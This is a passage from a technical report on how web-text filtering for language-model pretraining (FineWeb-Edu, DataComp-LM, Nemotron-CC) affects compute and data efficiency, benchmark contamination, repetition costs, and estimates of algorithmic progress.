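Penedo and colleagues list WikiText, the Wikipedia collection that Ho et al. used, among the sources on which the FineWeb-Edu model has lower perplexity than the FineWeb model. If a lab had published the FineWeb model one year and the FineWeb-Edu model the next, with the same number of parameters and training tokens, the lower perplexity would count as algorithmic progress under Ho et al.'s formula.

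The size of the effect depends heavily on which articles are tested. On the general Wikipedia sample, perplexity improved slightly, from 8.74 to 8.61 before rounding. With the exponent of about 0.04 from the fit to historical models, that would count as roughly 1.2x more effective data, while the improvement on natural science articles would count as nearly 8x. On arts and entertainment articles, the same filter would appear to make the data much less effective. Even the direction is uncertain for Wikipedia as a whole, since FineWeb-Edu did slightly worse on a second general sample, with a perplexity of 12.2 against 12.0. These conversions are crude because they ignore every part of the loss except the data term, but they show that an unrecorded filter can shift a Wikipedia-based trend by a small or large amount.

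The gains on Wikipedia may be partly because the classifier favours Wikipedia's style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. Some of the increase could be justified, since a rewrite can make a muddled page clearer and the scoring criteria reward clarity. Still, a filter that raises the share of encyclopaedic prose in the training data should make a model better at predicting such prose.

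A simpler possible explanation for some of the improvement on Wikipedia is that the training data included some of the test articles. FineWeb contains some Wikipedia pages, and a filter for educational text probably keeps a larger share of them than of the web in general. Penedo and colleagues deliberately did not remove overlaps between the corpora and the perplexity tests, because they wanted to know how well each corpus covers each domain.

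### Tokens read and tokens screened

The 38 billion tokens that the model read are only the part of the candidate pool that passed the filter. With 1.3 trillion tokens kept out of 15 trillion, a yield of 38 billion requires screening about

38 billion × 15/1.3 ≈ 440 billion

tokens of FineWeb. The ratio is similar if the count goes back another stage, to the 36 trillion tokens that were left after basic filtering.

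| To reach about 33% on MMLU | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model reads | 350 billion | 38 billion |
| FineWeb tokens needed | 350 billion | 440 billion |
| Tokens needed after basic filtering only | 840 billion | 1.05 trillion |

The filter cuts data needs about ninefold by the count in the first row, but raises them by about a quarter by the counts in the other two. All are correct, and which to use depends on the question. A developer who pays for training cares mostly about the tokens that the model reads, while someone asking how much human writing must exist before a model can reach a given score should count the tokens in the pool. The 300 billion Matrix tokens in the headline comparison aren't raw text either, because Matrix's developers selected their data from a pool of their own. Applying the pool count to Matrix would require the size of that pool.

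Screening takes little compute compared with training. If the 6,000 hours for the full corpus scale down in proportion, screening 440 billion tokens takes about 180 hours. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports that training a 1-billion-parameter model on 119 billion tokens takes about 1,100 hours on the same type of chip. Scaled to 1.71 billion parameters, that is about 600 hours for 38 billion tokens and 5,500 hours for 350 billion. Including screening reduces the compute saving from 9x to about 7x.

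This works as long as the pool is much bigger than the training run. Longer runs eventually use up the 1.3 trillion filtered tokens, and the developer then has to repeat text or accept lower-scoring pages. Nemotron-CC was designed to address this problem. Hugging Face also released a version of FineWeb-Edu with a threshold of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens.

### Replications

Messmer and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, reran the English comparison with a smaller model, a different token vocabulary and only the most recent snapshots. After 119 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 34.7% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb scored 30.3%. On the easier part of ARC, the scores were 69.7% and 58.8%. The losses also reappeared, with HellaSwag falling from 59.3% to 57.0% and PIQA from 76.2% to 74.1%. Each result comes from a single run, but this independent team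 found gains and losses on the same kinds of tests as the original comparison.

Their main experiment extends filtering to other languages. They trained small classifiers to tell well-structured, knowledge-rich examples from ordinary web pages, and kept the top 10% of the Chinese, German and French text in a multilingual version of FineWeb. In the best case, a model matched the unfiltered corpus's score on MMLU-type questions with 15% of the tokens, a token multiplier of nearly 7x. The gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish, where less text was available and they kept more than half of it. If the whole pool is counted, the filtered model again needed more text than the unfiltered one. It trained on 15% of a 119-billion-token run, or about 18 billion tokens, which at the reported retention rates would have been selected from 150 to 200 billion.

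This filter is more closely tied to the benchmark used to test it than FineWeb-Edu's is, because its good examples included about 14,000 questions from MMLU. The language models never trained on those questions directly. To check for leaks, Messmer and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with an English benchmark and retrained the models. On English MMLU, the filter's lead over plain FineWeb shrank from 3.7 points to 1.7, though they describe the effect on their results as slight. The lead hardly changed on the easier part of ARC. With one run per condition, the drop on MMLU could be chance. It could also mean that much of the MMLU lead came from the 0.19% of documents that the check removed.

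Filtering by educational value has also worked in Arabic. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a guide to building an Arabic model, compares two filters for Arabic web text. The educational filter gave the highest average score over ten benchmarks, although it kept a fifth less text.

Developers still use FineWeb-Edu, for example in *EngGPT2* (2026), but better filters are available. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) replaced FineWeb-Edu with text from a newer educational filter, which raised accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag by roughly three to five points in matched single runs. The mixture that also included general web text did best on general tasks. So a better filter can make a model trained in 2026 beat one trained in 2024 with an otherwise identical recipe, even if both developers wanted the same kind of page.

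### Borrowed judgement

The filter depends on Llama 3's ability to recognize good school texts, and Llama 3 was trained on trillions of tokens. The 38 billion tokens in the headline result don't include that training data, just as the usual compute count for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. A developer with only web text and no existing model could not have built this classifier from 440 billion tokens.

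A model trained on FineWeb-Edu depends on Llama more narrowly than a student model depends on its teacher in ordinary distillation, where the student reads text that the teacher wrote. Only Llama's scores are passed to the classifier. Each score is one of six values, so all 460,000 hold at most about 150 kilobytes of information. The scores influence which web pages the new model is trained on, but every fact it learns still comes from those pages.

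That view can be wrong. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to score 100 pages by the same criteria, three students to a page, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a newer Llama model. The gap on typical pages may be smaller, because the sample was the pages whose scores had changed most after the Wikipedia-style rewrite. Penedo and colleagues report 82% agreement between the classifier and Llama, but that figure can't reveal mistakes that the two share.

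Large developers had used the same method before FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face quotes Meta's statement, in its Llama 3 announcement, that Llama 2 helped build the quality classifiers for Llama 3's training text. It also quotes Microsoft's description of Phi-3's web data as heavily filtered by "educational level". Better models make better filters, which let the next models be trained with less compute, so some of the gain from data depended on earlier progress in algorithms and scale.

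## DataComp-LM: many corpora, one training recipe

FineWeb-Edu's developers compared a handful of corpora under one training recipe. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned that method into a public benchmark with far more corpora and larger models. All participants start from the same pool, 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl snapshots between 2013 and 2022. The benchmark excludes later snapshots partly to avoid machine-written text. Participants filter the pool, or in a separate track mix in other sources, and then train a model with code they may not change.

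The benchmark has five scales, which fix the model size and the number of training tokens as well as the recipe.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Candidate pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 469 billion |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.64 trillion |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.18 trillion |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 7.85 trillion |
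| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 15.7 trillion |

At every scale, the pool is 57 times the size of the training run, so a filter can discard 98% of the pool before any text has to be repeated.

DataComp-LM evaluates each model on 53 tests. The main summary score, CORE, averages results from 22 of these tests that give a steady signal even for small models, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Models at the same scale share an architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so any difference between their scores must come from the corpus or chance. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments this way.

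### Does the choice of recipe matter?

A fixed recipe could still suit one corpus better than another. To check, Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on two older corpora, C4 and RedPajama, and on their own best corpus, DCLM-Baseline, with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The corpora ranked in the same order on CORE every time, though DCLM-Baseline's lead over RedPajama varied from 3.0 to 5.3 points. Corpora also ranked similarly under two other architectures, one of which, Mamba, isn't a transformer.

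One of their experiments fills in all four cells of the table that the historical record leaves half empty. It crosses two learning-rate settings with and without the classifier that produces DCLM-Baseline, at 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. These are the CORE scores:

| | No classifier | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower learning rate** | 38.3 | 41.0 |
| **Higher learning rate** | 39.7 | 44.1 |

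The filter adds 2.7 points at the lower learning rate and 4.4 at the higher one. Both changes together add 5.8 points, more than the 4.1 expected from adding their separate gains, although Li and colleagues describe the gains as orthogonal. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made attributes about three fifths of the improvement to the filter. But each combination was run only once, so the interaction could be noise, and a change of learning rate is a small part of how training recipes have changed since 2012. This split therefore can't be used as an estimate of the historical one.

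The recipe may also slightly favour DCLM-Baseline at the largest scales, because the team chose the learning rate for those scales by testing several on an earlier version of that corpus and did not tune it on the older corpora.

### A simple filter with unusual examples

DCLM-Baseline begins with better text extraction. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text for each page, but it includes menus, copyright notices and other clutter. Several older corpora, including C4 and RedPajama, use this text. At 1.4 billion parameters, replacing it with text from a dedicated extraction tool raised CORE from 20.7 to 24.1, a larger gain than the classifier later added at the same size.

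Filtering rules copied from RefinedWeb then reduce the pool to about a fifth of its original documents, and deduplication reduces it to about 14%. A classifier keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the remaining documents, leaving 1.4% of the original documents, or 3.8 trillion tokens.

The classifier uses fastText, a small program that scores a document using only the words and pairs of adjacent words it contains. Li and colleagues trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages to estimate the probability that a new page belongs with the good examples. Running it takes little computation. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, estimates that fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors. The FineWeb-Edu classifier needed 6,000 hours on graphics chips for the same amount.

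More elaborate filters did worse than the fastText classifier. At 1.4 billion parameters, fastText gave a CORE score of 30.2, against 27.5 with no classifier. Asking a language model whether each page was suitable for training gave 28.6, and selecting pages from well-linked websites gave 26.1.

The choice of good examples mattered more than the choice of filtering method. The usual examples were Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked by Reddit users, roughly the mixture OpenAI used to filter text for GPT-3. Li and colleagues instead took half of their examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training assistants, and half from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", joining each question to its top-rated answer. They compared the options by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, keeping the top 10% of pages each time.

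| Good examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Approximate GPT-3 mixture | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The row without a classifier comes from the learning-rate experiment, which used the same settings. All three conventional filters scored worse on CORE than no classifier. Applying any of them strictly would have discarded nine tenths of the text and produced a worse model.

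With the same pool, classifier software, threshold and training recipe, the instruction-style examples scored 5.3 points higher than Wikipedia. Elsewhere in the study, doubling the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model added 3 to 5 points, so the better examples had roughly the same effect as training on two to three times as many tokens.

### Why question-and-answer text?

One possible reason is that people answering forum questions explain things, and explanations contain more to learn per token than most web pages. Another is that the tests consist largely of questions and answers, so a filter that selects for such text gives the model practice for them.

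The filter seems to respond to form as well as content. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples and examined its odd decisions. It concluded that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles and other text that isn't in question-and-answer form as low quality.

Later filters are tied more closely to the benchmarks. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared a filter based on the DataComp-LM examples with one that ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. The benchmark-based filter averaged 53.8%, against 51.4% for the other. In an earlier study, the same approach gave a 2.1x compute multiplier over DCLM-Baseline. *FLUX* (2026) combines both kinds of classifier and reports better models than the DataComp-LM pipeline produces, while keeping 50 billion tokens of one web snapshot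 instead of 40 billion.

Benchmark scores rose when the good examples changed from encyclopaedia articles to answers to questions, and again when they changed to the benchmarks themselves. Test matching would produce both rises, but better explanations in the training text could also produce the first. The scores alone aren't enough to separate these two causes.

Some results fit the idea that the filter improves more than a model's familiarity with instructions. Li and colleagues later trained their largest model directly on instruction data, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 52%. This suggests that the filter had not already supplied everything such data offers. But the same training lowered accuracy on MMLU by a point.

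DataComp-LM also tested replacing a third of the training text with sources traditionally considered high-quality: Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange posts. This raised CORE by 2.2 points for C4 but lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline.

### People could not pick the useful pages

Sixteen AI researchers, a mix of graduate students and professors, judged whether 499 random documents would be useful for training a language model. Three people rated each document, and pairs of annotators agreed 71% of the time on average. Their instructions included labelled examples, such as a telephone prayer line's web page as a bad document and a recipe for noodles with mushrooms as a good one.

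Li and colleagues then found that the filters that agreed best with these judgements did not produce the best models. The filter that asked a language model about each page matched the human ratings most closely, scoring about 82% where chance is 50%, but the model trained on the data it selected had a CORE score of only about 28.5. The best and worst fastText filters both had about 73% agreement with the humans, although they produced quite different models.

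The annotators had seen a list of the tests and been told to keep them in mind. They may have failed because they judged one page at a time. A good page can add little to a corpus that already has thousands like it, and Li and colleagues suspect that people would choose too narrow a range of documents. "Quality" here means whatever raises scores on these tests. The sample of 499 is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a careful reader can recognise quality in this sense and that a filter merely automates that judgement.

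### How much compute the corpus saves

A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on C4 both scored 37.1 on CORE. Training took 9.4 × 10²⁰ operations for the first and 5.7 × 10²¹ for the second, a compute multiplier of about 6x. The token multiplier is only 2.5x (56 billion tokens instead of 138 billion), about the square root of the compute multiplier, because the DCLM-Baseline model is also 2.5 times smaller.

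Interpolating between the C4 results gives smaller compute savings for smaller models, roughly 3x at 412 million parameters and a little under 4x at 1.4 billion. Each number depends on single runs, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't properly measure variation between runs. If the pattern is real, small experiments understate how much compute curation saves in large ones.

DCLM-Baseline also beat FineWeb-Edu at 6.9 billion parameters, scoring 44.1 after 138 billion tokens, while FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 after twice as many. At the smallest scale, FineWeb-Edu was slightly ahead.

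In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use these results to judge how much data selection could have contributed to the 22,000x gain that Ho et al. estimated. They conclude that most historical web corpora lie within about 3x of one another in compute efficiency for training runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. For DCLM-Baseline, they cite a larger gain of 10x, somewhat more than the 6x over C4.

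The benchmark's scores are consistent with the narrow range. Training on RefinedWeb, the best of the older corpora, takes about half as much compute as training on C4 to reach the same CORE score. A 2020 article described C4, and RefinedWeb followed in 2023. At Ho et al.'s rate of one halving every eight months, required compute would have fallen about 23x in those three years, so a factor of two is about a fifth of the expected change on a log scale. DCLM-Baseline then reduced required compute by about 3x relative to RefinedWeb in roughly one year, which is about the reduction that Ho et al.'s rate implies for that period.

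On this evidence, web-text filtering is a modest confound in estimates that end in 2023 and a much larger one in estimates that end later. But the evidence covers only public corpora, and companies may have had better private ones earlier. It also uses benchmark scores, whereas Ho et al. used perplexity. Gundlach and colleagues ran no dataset experiments of their own and treat their figure for data as highly uncertain.

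### Comparisons with Llama

The best-known claims for DCLM-Baseline compare models trained on it with models from other developers, which used different recipes as well as different corpora. A 7-billion-parameter DCLM model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens answered 64% of MMLU questions correctly. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.6 times as much compute.

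That ratio isn't a compute multiplier, because the scores aren't equal. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the usual 20, and at that point each extra token improves a model very little. Stopping slightly short of its score would therefore save a lot of compute on any corpus.

The 2.6-trillion-token run had advantages beyond DCLM-Baseline. Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to the corpus. They finished training with two separate cooldowns, in which the learning rate falls almost to zero, on a mixture of mathematics and more strictly filtered web pages, then averaged the two resulting models. Before the cooldowns, after 2 trillion tokens, the model scored only about 52% on MMLU. The ordinary benchmark run, which had completed its learning-rate decay, scored nearly the same with 276 billion tokens.

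The DCLM-Baseline model is almost the same size as Llama 2 7B but was trained on 280 billion tokens rather than 2 trillion, so it used about 7x fewer tokens and 7x less compute. It scored higher on MMLU (50.8% against 45.8%) and about the same on CORE (48.9 against 49.2), but Llama 2 was ahead over all 53 tests.

RedPajama offers a rough check on how much another developer's recipe can distort such a comparison. A model trained on 138 billion tokens of RedPajama with the benchmark's recipe had a CORE score of 37.8. The company that released RedPajama, Together, trained its own 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and it scored 39.4. At 3 points per doubling, seven times as much text should have added about 8 points instead of 1.6. The difference in recipe is the most likely reason for most of the shortfall. Anyone who compared Together's model with one trained on DCLM-Baseline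 would therefore credit DCLM-Baseline with a gain that came partly from better training.

### Removing leaked test questions

To test whether leaked questions explained the high scores, Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for pages that contained an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options. For long questions, they matched only the last sentence, to miss fewer copies. They deleted the matching text and retrained the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens. MMLU accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. When they followed the same procedure for HellaSwag, its score rose from 77.9% to 78.4%. These small increases are probably due to chance, but because neither score fell, verbatim copies are unlikely to explain the results.

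This kind of search misses reworded or translated questions. The procedure also removes only the matching question from a page, so a model could still train on the rest of a study guide for the same exam. In the multilingual filtering study, by contrast, Messmer and colleagues removed whole documents, and the lead on MMLU shrank.

The filter makes any leak that slips through more serious. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, mixed benchmark questions into ordinary text and scored everything with several quality classifiers. The DataComp-LM classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of documents. Keeping only the top 5% would make a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training text, and DCLM-Baseline's 10% threshold would make it about 10 times as common. The result also shows that the classifier favors text that resembles exam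 questions, and removing exact copies of benchmark questions does not change this.

### The format of MMLU changes the apparent data need

In this benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 26.3% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. FineWeb-Edu's developers reported 33.6% for a model a quarter of the size trained on 38 billion tokens. Both results can be right because the two groups ask the MMLU questions differently.

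FineWeb-Edu's developers used LightEval, a testing program that picks the answer whose full text the model assigns the highest probability. DataComp-LM uses LLM Foundry, which compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. A model may assign a high probability to an answer's text without having learned to connect that answer to its letter. Li and colleagues reproduced the published FineWeb-Edu scores with LightEval, but with LLM Foundry, all their models with about a billion parameters scored around 25%.

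The letter format therefore hides early learning and then shows a sudden jump. The FineWeb-Edu model's score rose from 26.3% to 37.3% when its training text doubled. The test can't provide a token multiplier while a model remains at chance. Falcon 7B, an outside model, still scored 27.4% after a trillion tokens, while a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 38.3% after 138 billion. On these scores alone, the token multiplier is above 7x with no upper limit, but part of it may only reflect how early each model learned to answer with a letter.

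The format also affects which corpus looks better. After 276 billion tokens, models trained on DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu had similar MMLU scores under LightEval, but DCLM-Baseline was ahead by close to 10 points under LLM Foundry. Models might well learn the letter format sooner from a corpus whose filter favours question-and-answer pages. LightEval, however, gives strong models similar scores, so it could be hiding a real difference in knowledge. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all scored 43% to 44% with it, compared with 56% to 62% under LLM Foundry. DCLM-Baseline's 7-point lead on CORE also suggests that the letter format doesn't fully explain its advantage.

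## Nemotron-CC: whether strict filtering still pays in long training runs

DataComp-LM gave every training run a pool with 57 times as many tokens as the run needed, so even strict filters left enough text. The largest commercial runs don't have that margin. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, whereas DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion and FineWeb-Edu 1.3 trillion. Both corpora also contain many near-duplicates, because their developers removed duplicates within separate parts of the crawl but not across them. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) puts the unique text at about 1 trillion tokens for DCLM-Baseline and 0.2 trillion for FineWeb-Edu.

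A developer who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline would therefore have to repeat its unique text about 15 times or add pages that its filter rejected. Su and colleagues at NVIDIA built the Nemotron-CC corpus to get more good text from the same crawl.

### More good text from the same crawl

Some of the extra text came from changes to extraction and filtering. On 13 snapshots of Common Crawl, switching to a different extraction tool yielded 29% more text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scores 3 or higher. The usual hand-written rules against clutter and repetition were discarding 18% of this text, so Nemotron-CC exempts pages that classifiers rate highly. With 8-billion-parameter models, this exemption raised MMLU accuracy from 54.1% to 57.5% and barely changed the average score on the other tests.

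Nemotron-CC also obtained more high-quality tokens by combining classifiers. In one snapshot, only 10% of the documents selected by either the FineWeb-Edu or the DataComp-LM classifier were selected by both. Nemotron-CC uses the DataComp-LM classifier and two new educational ones, trained on labels from two different language models. Each classifier sorts all documents into 20 ranked groups, and each document keeps the best of its three ranks. In a trial, this method classified 25% of the tokens as high quality, compared with 8% to 14% for single classifiers. Models trained on the larger selection scored slightly better on average than models trained on any of the smaller ones.

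The team also had a 12-billion-parameter language model rewrite low-rated pages once, in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter. The model rewrote the best 0.45 trillion tokens in five ways, including as summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs, which produced another 1.5 trillion tokens. Unlike a model that writes textbooks from scratch, it was supposed to add no facts of its own, but Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate.

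The full corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are unique original text and 1.9 trillion are synthetic. A high-quality subset has 1.1 trillion, nearly half of them synthetic question-and-answer pairs.

### Results at 1 trillion and 15 trillion tokens

To compare corpora, Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The corpus being tested supplied 73% of the text, and a fixed mixture of code, books, papers and other sources supplied the rest.

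| Corpus | Unique original tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The full corpus has more than four times as much unique text as DCLM-Baseline and matches its accuracy at this training length. The high-quality subset does better, but some of its synthetic questions are multiple-choice, like MMLU's, and the team did not remove leaked test questions from the corpus. They also defined the quality levels by how much a model's benchmark scores improved when it was trained on text from each of the 20 groups. Some of the subset's 5.6-point lead over DCLM-Baseline on MMLU may therefore come from training on the test task.

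The long training run used 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The model scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens. Its average over all ten tests, including MMLU, was 64.7, against 64.2 for Llama. Without MMLU, both averages are about 64.1.

This comparison doesn't show whether strict filtering helps in long runs, because Llama's recipe and corpus both differ from NVIDIA's, and nobody trained a matching model on 15 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Su and colleagues expect their corpus to outperform DCLM-Baseline at that length because it has more unique text. How likely this is depends on how quickly text becomes less useful when it is repeated in training.

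### What repeated text is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* offers a formula. Suppose that a developer has U unique tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass. The model learns about as much as it would from

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

fresh tokens. The constant R\*, fitted to training runs on C4, is about 15. The first few repeats are nearly as good as new text: after four epochs, a model with 8.7 billion parameters had only 0.5% higher loss than one trained on the same number of fresh tokens. But no amount of repetition is worth more than 16U.

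A strict filter might leave 1 trillion unique tokens and a looser one 4.4 trillion, similar to the counts for DCLM-Baseline and the full Nemotron-CC. Suppose each fresh token of the strict text is worth 1.5 tokens of the looser text. (Nemotron-CC did not have to accept this loss of quality, but simply lowering a filter's threshold usually would cause one.) In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the strict text is repeated 14 times. The formula gives 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−14/15)) ≈ 10.1 trillion effective tokens, worth 15.2 trillion fresh tokens of the looser text. The looser text needs only 3.4 epochs and yields 14.2 trillion effective tokens.

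| Training tokens | Strict filter, effective tokens | Looser filter, effective tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 1.5 |
| 4 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 1.4 |
| 15 trillion | 15.2 trillion | 14.2 trillion | 1.07 |
| 40 trillion | 22.3 trillion | 31.9 trillion | 0.7 |

The strict filter is better for training runs of up to about 18 trillion tokens, and the looser one is better for longer runs. This crossover depends heavily on the assumed quality advantage. It would come at just under 10 trillion tokens if one strictly filtered token were worth 1.25 loosely filtered ones, and at about 35 trillion if it were worth 2.

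More recent measurements suggest that heavy repetition is worse than the formula implies. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text, using models of up to 361 million parameters in their main grid. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four to five epochs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs with 300. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check, the final loss was higher than after a single pass over the same text. The formula can't represent this because it never gives repeated tokens a negative value.

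Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's fitted curve gives a half-value point of about 16 epochs, though this extrapolates far beyond the range they tested. The strict text in the example would then be worth roughly 12 trillion tokens instead of 15.2 trillion, which would probably put the looser filter ahead.

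The best number of epochs also depends on model size. On 1 billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A filtered corpus that is large enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next, even if the developer repeats it the same number of times.

Repeating text does less harm when it is mixed with fresh text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a small target collection with an effectively unlimited supply of general text. Across more than 2,000 runs, they found that the best number of passes over the target collection could reach 15 to 20. So a developer may be able to repeat a small amount of excellent text many times if it makes up only part of the corpus.

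### The best threshold changes with the budget

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, observed the reversal in models that learn to match images with captions. They applied a standard filter that keeps the best tenth of a pool of 128 million examples. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, models using the filtered set scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tests than models using the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million, when the filtered examples had each been seen more than 30 times, the models using the unfiltered pool scored higher. These models learn by comparing examples with one another, so the crossover point may differ for language models.

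Sedova and colleagues found a similar crossover in small language models. They ranked web pages with the DataComp-LM classifier, limited the top 1% to 26 million tokens, and scaled the broader selections in proportion. The top 5% gave the lowest loss at first, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. The broader selection did better even though the test text was the classifier's own set of good examples, which should favour strict filtering.

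Repetition may not be the only reason to loosen a filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that the best share of data to keep rose with compute even when no text was repeated, from the top 3% at 10²⁰ operations to a predicted 30% at 10²³. The 30% figure is extrapolated from scaling runs that used less than 10²² operations. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with quality classifiers and found none distinguishable from noise. They suspect that the extrapolation explains the disagreement.

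### Evidence that strict filters last

Corpora that produce better models in small experiments mostly do so in larger ones too. Li and colleagues found this in DataComp-LM for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the benchmark-matching study extends it to longer runs. At 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model trained on data selected by the DataComp-LM filter still scored higher than the one trained on the lightly processed pool that data came from, by 63.1% to 54.6% on MMLU and by 64.8 to 63.3 on the average of ten tests. The two models scored practically the same on HellaSwag and PIQA.

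However, these experiments don't test what happens when filtered data is scarce. The pool had 24 trillion tokens, including duplicates, so keeping the top tenth left 2.4 trillion for a run of 1.4 trillion. DataComp-LM's compute multiplier over C4 seemed to grow with scale, but its data pools grew with the training runs.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) did compare repeated text with fresh text. Some models were trained for ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline, and others for one epoch on the RefinedWeb-style corpus, ten times as large, from which the DataComp-LM filter had selected it. The repeated text produced better models at several compute budgets, up to 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

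That result depends on the training recipe. In the largest runs, doubling the weight decay raised the CORE score after ten epochs from 48.9 to 52.3, though training on unrepeated DCLM-Baseline text still gave 55.0. A lab that kept the usual weight decay would underestimate what the strict filter can do. Fang and colleagues also expect that once data is much scarcer than compute, repeating the larger corpus a couple of times will work better than strict filtering.

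### The case for no filter at all

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested filtering under extreme data scarcity. They applied five filters to 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text, including the full DataComp-LM pipeline, which kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They then increased model size and the number of epochs until results stopped improving or they ran out of compute. With at least 330 million parameters and enough training, models trained on the unfiltered text reached lower loss than those trained on any filtered version. Models of that size even benefited from extra web pages with the words in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together.

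A strict filter saves compute, but it also throws away information that a sufficiently large model could use. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token DataComp-LM pool would overtake training on its RefinedWeb-style subset at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Their largest experimental pool had 10 billion tokens, so this estimate extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger. They also measured mainly loss, not benchmark scores. They expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck, which includes every run so far.

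### A gain that cannot keep compounding

A curation multiplier is therefore specific to a run length and an amount of unique text. In the example above, the same filter has a multiplier of 1.5x at 1 trillion tokens but gives almost no benefit at 15 trillion. Most published multipliers come from short runs that barely repeat text. An analyst who uses them to estimate what data improvements contributed to the largest models could overestimate the effect of filtering.

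Developers can make the same mistake when choosing what to train on. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that small trial runs repeat a scarce source fewer times than the full run, and that standard methods for choosing a mixture ignore the difference. The remedy is to shrink the sources in the trial so that the model repeats them as often as in the full run.

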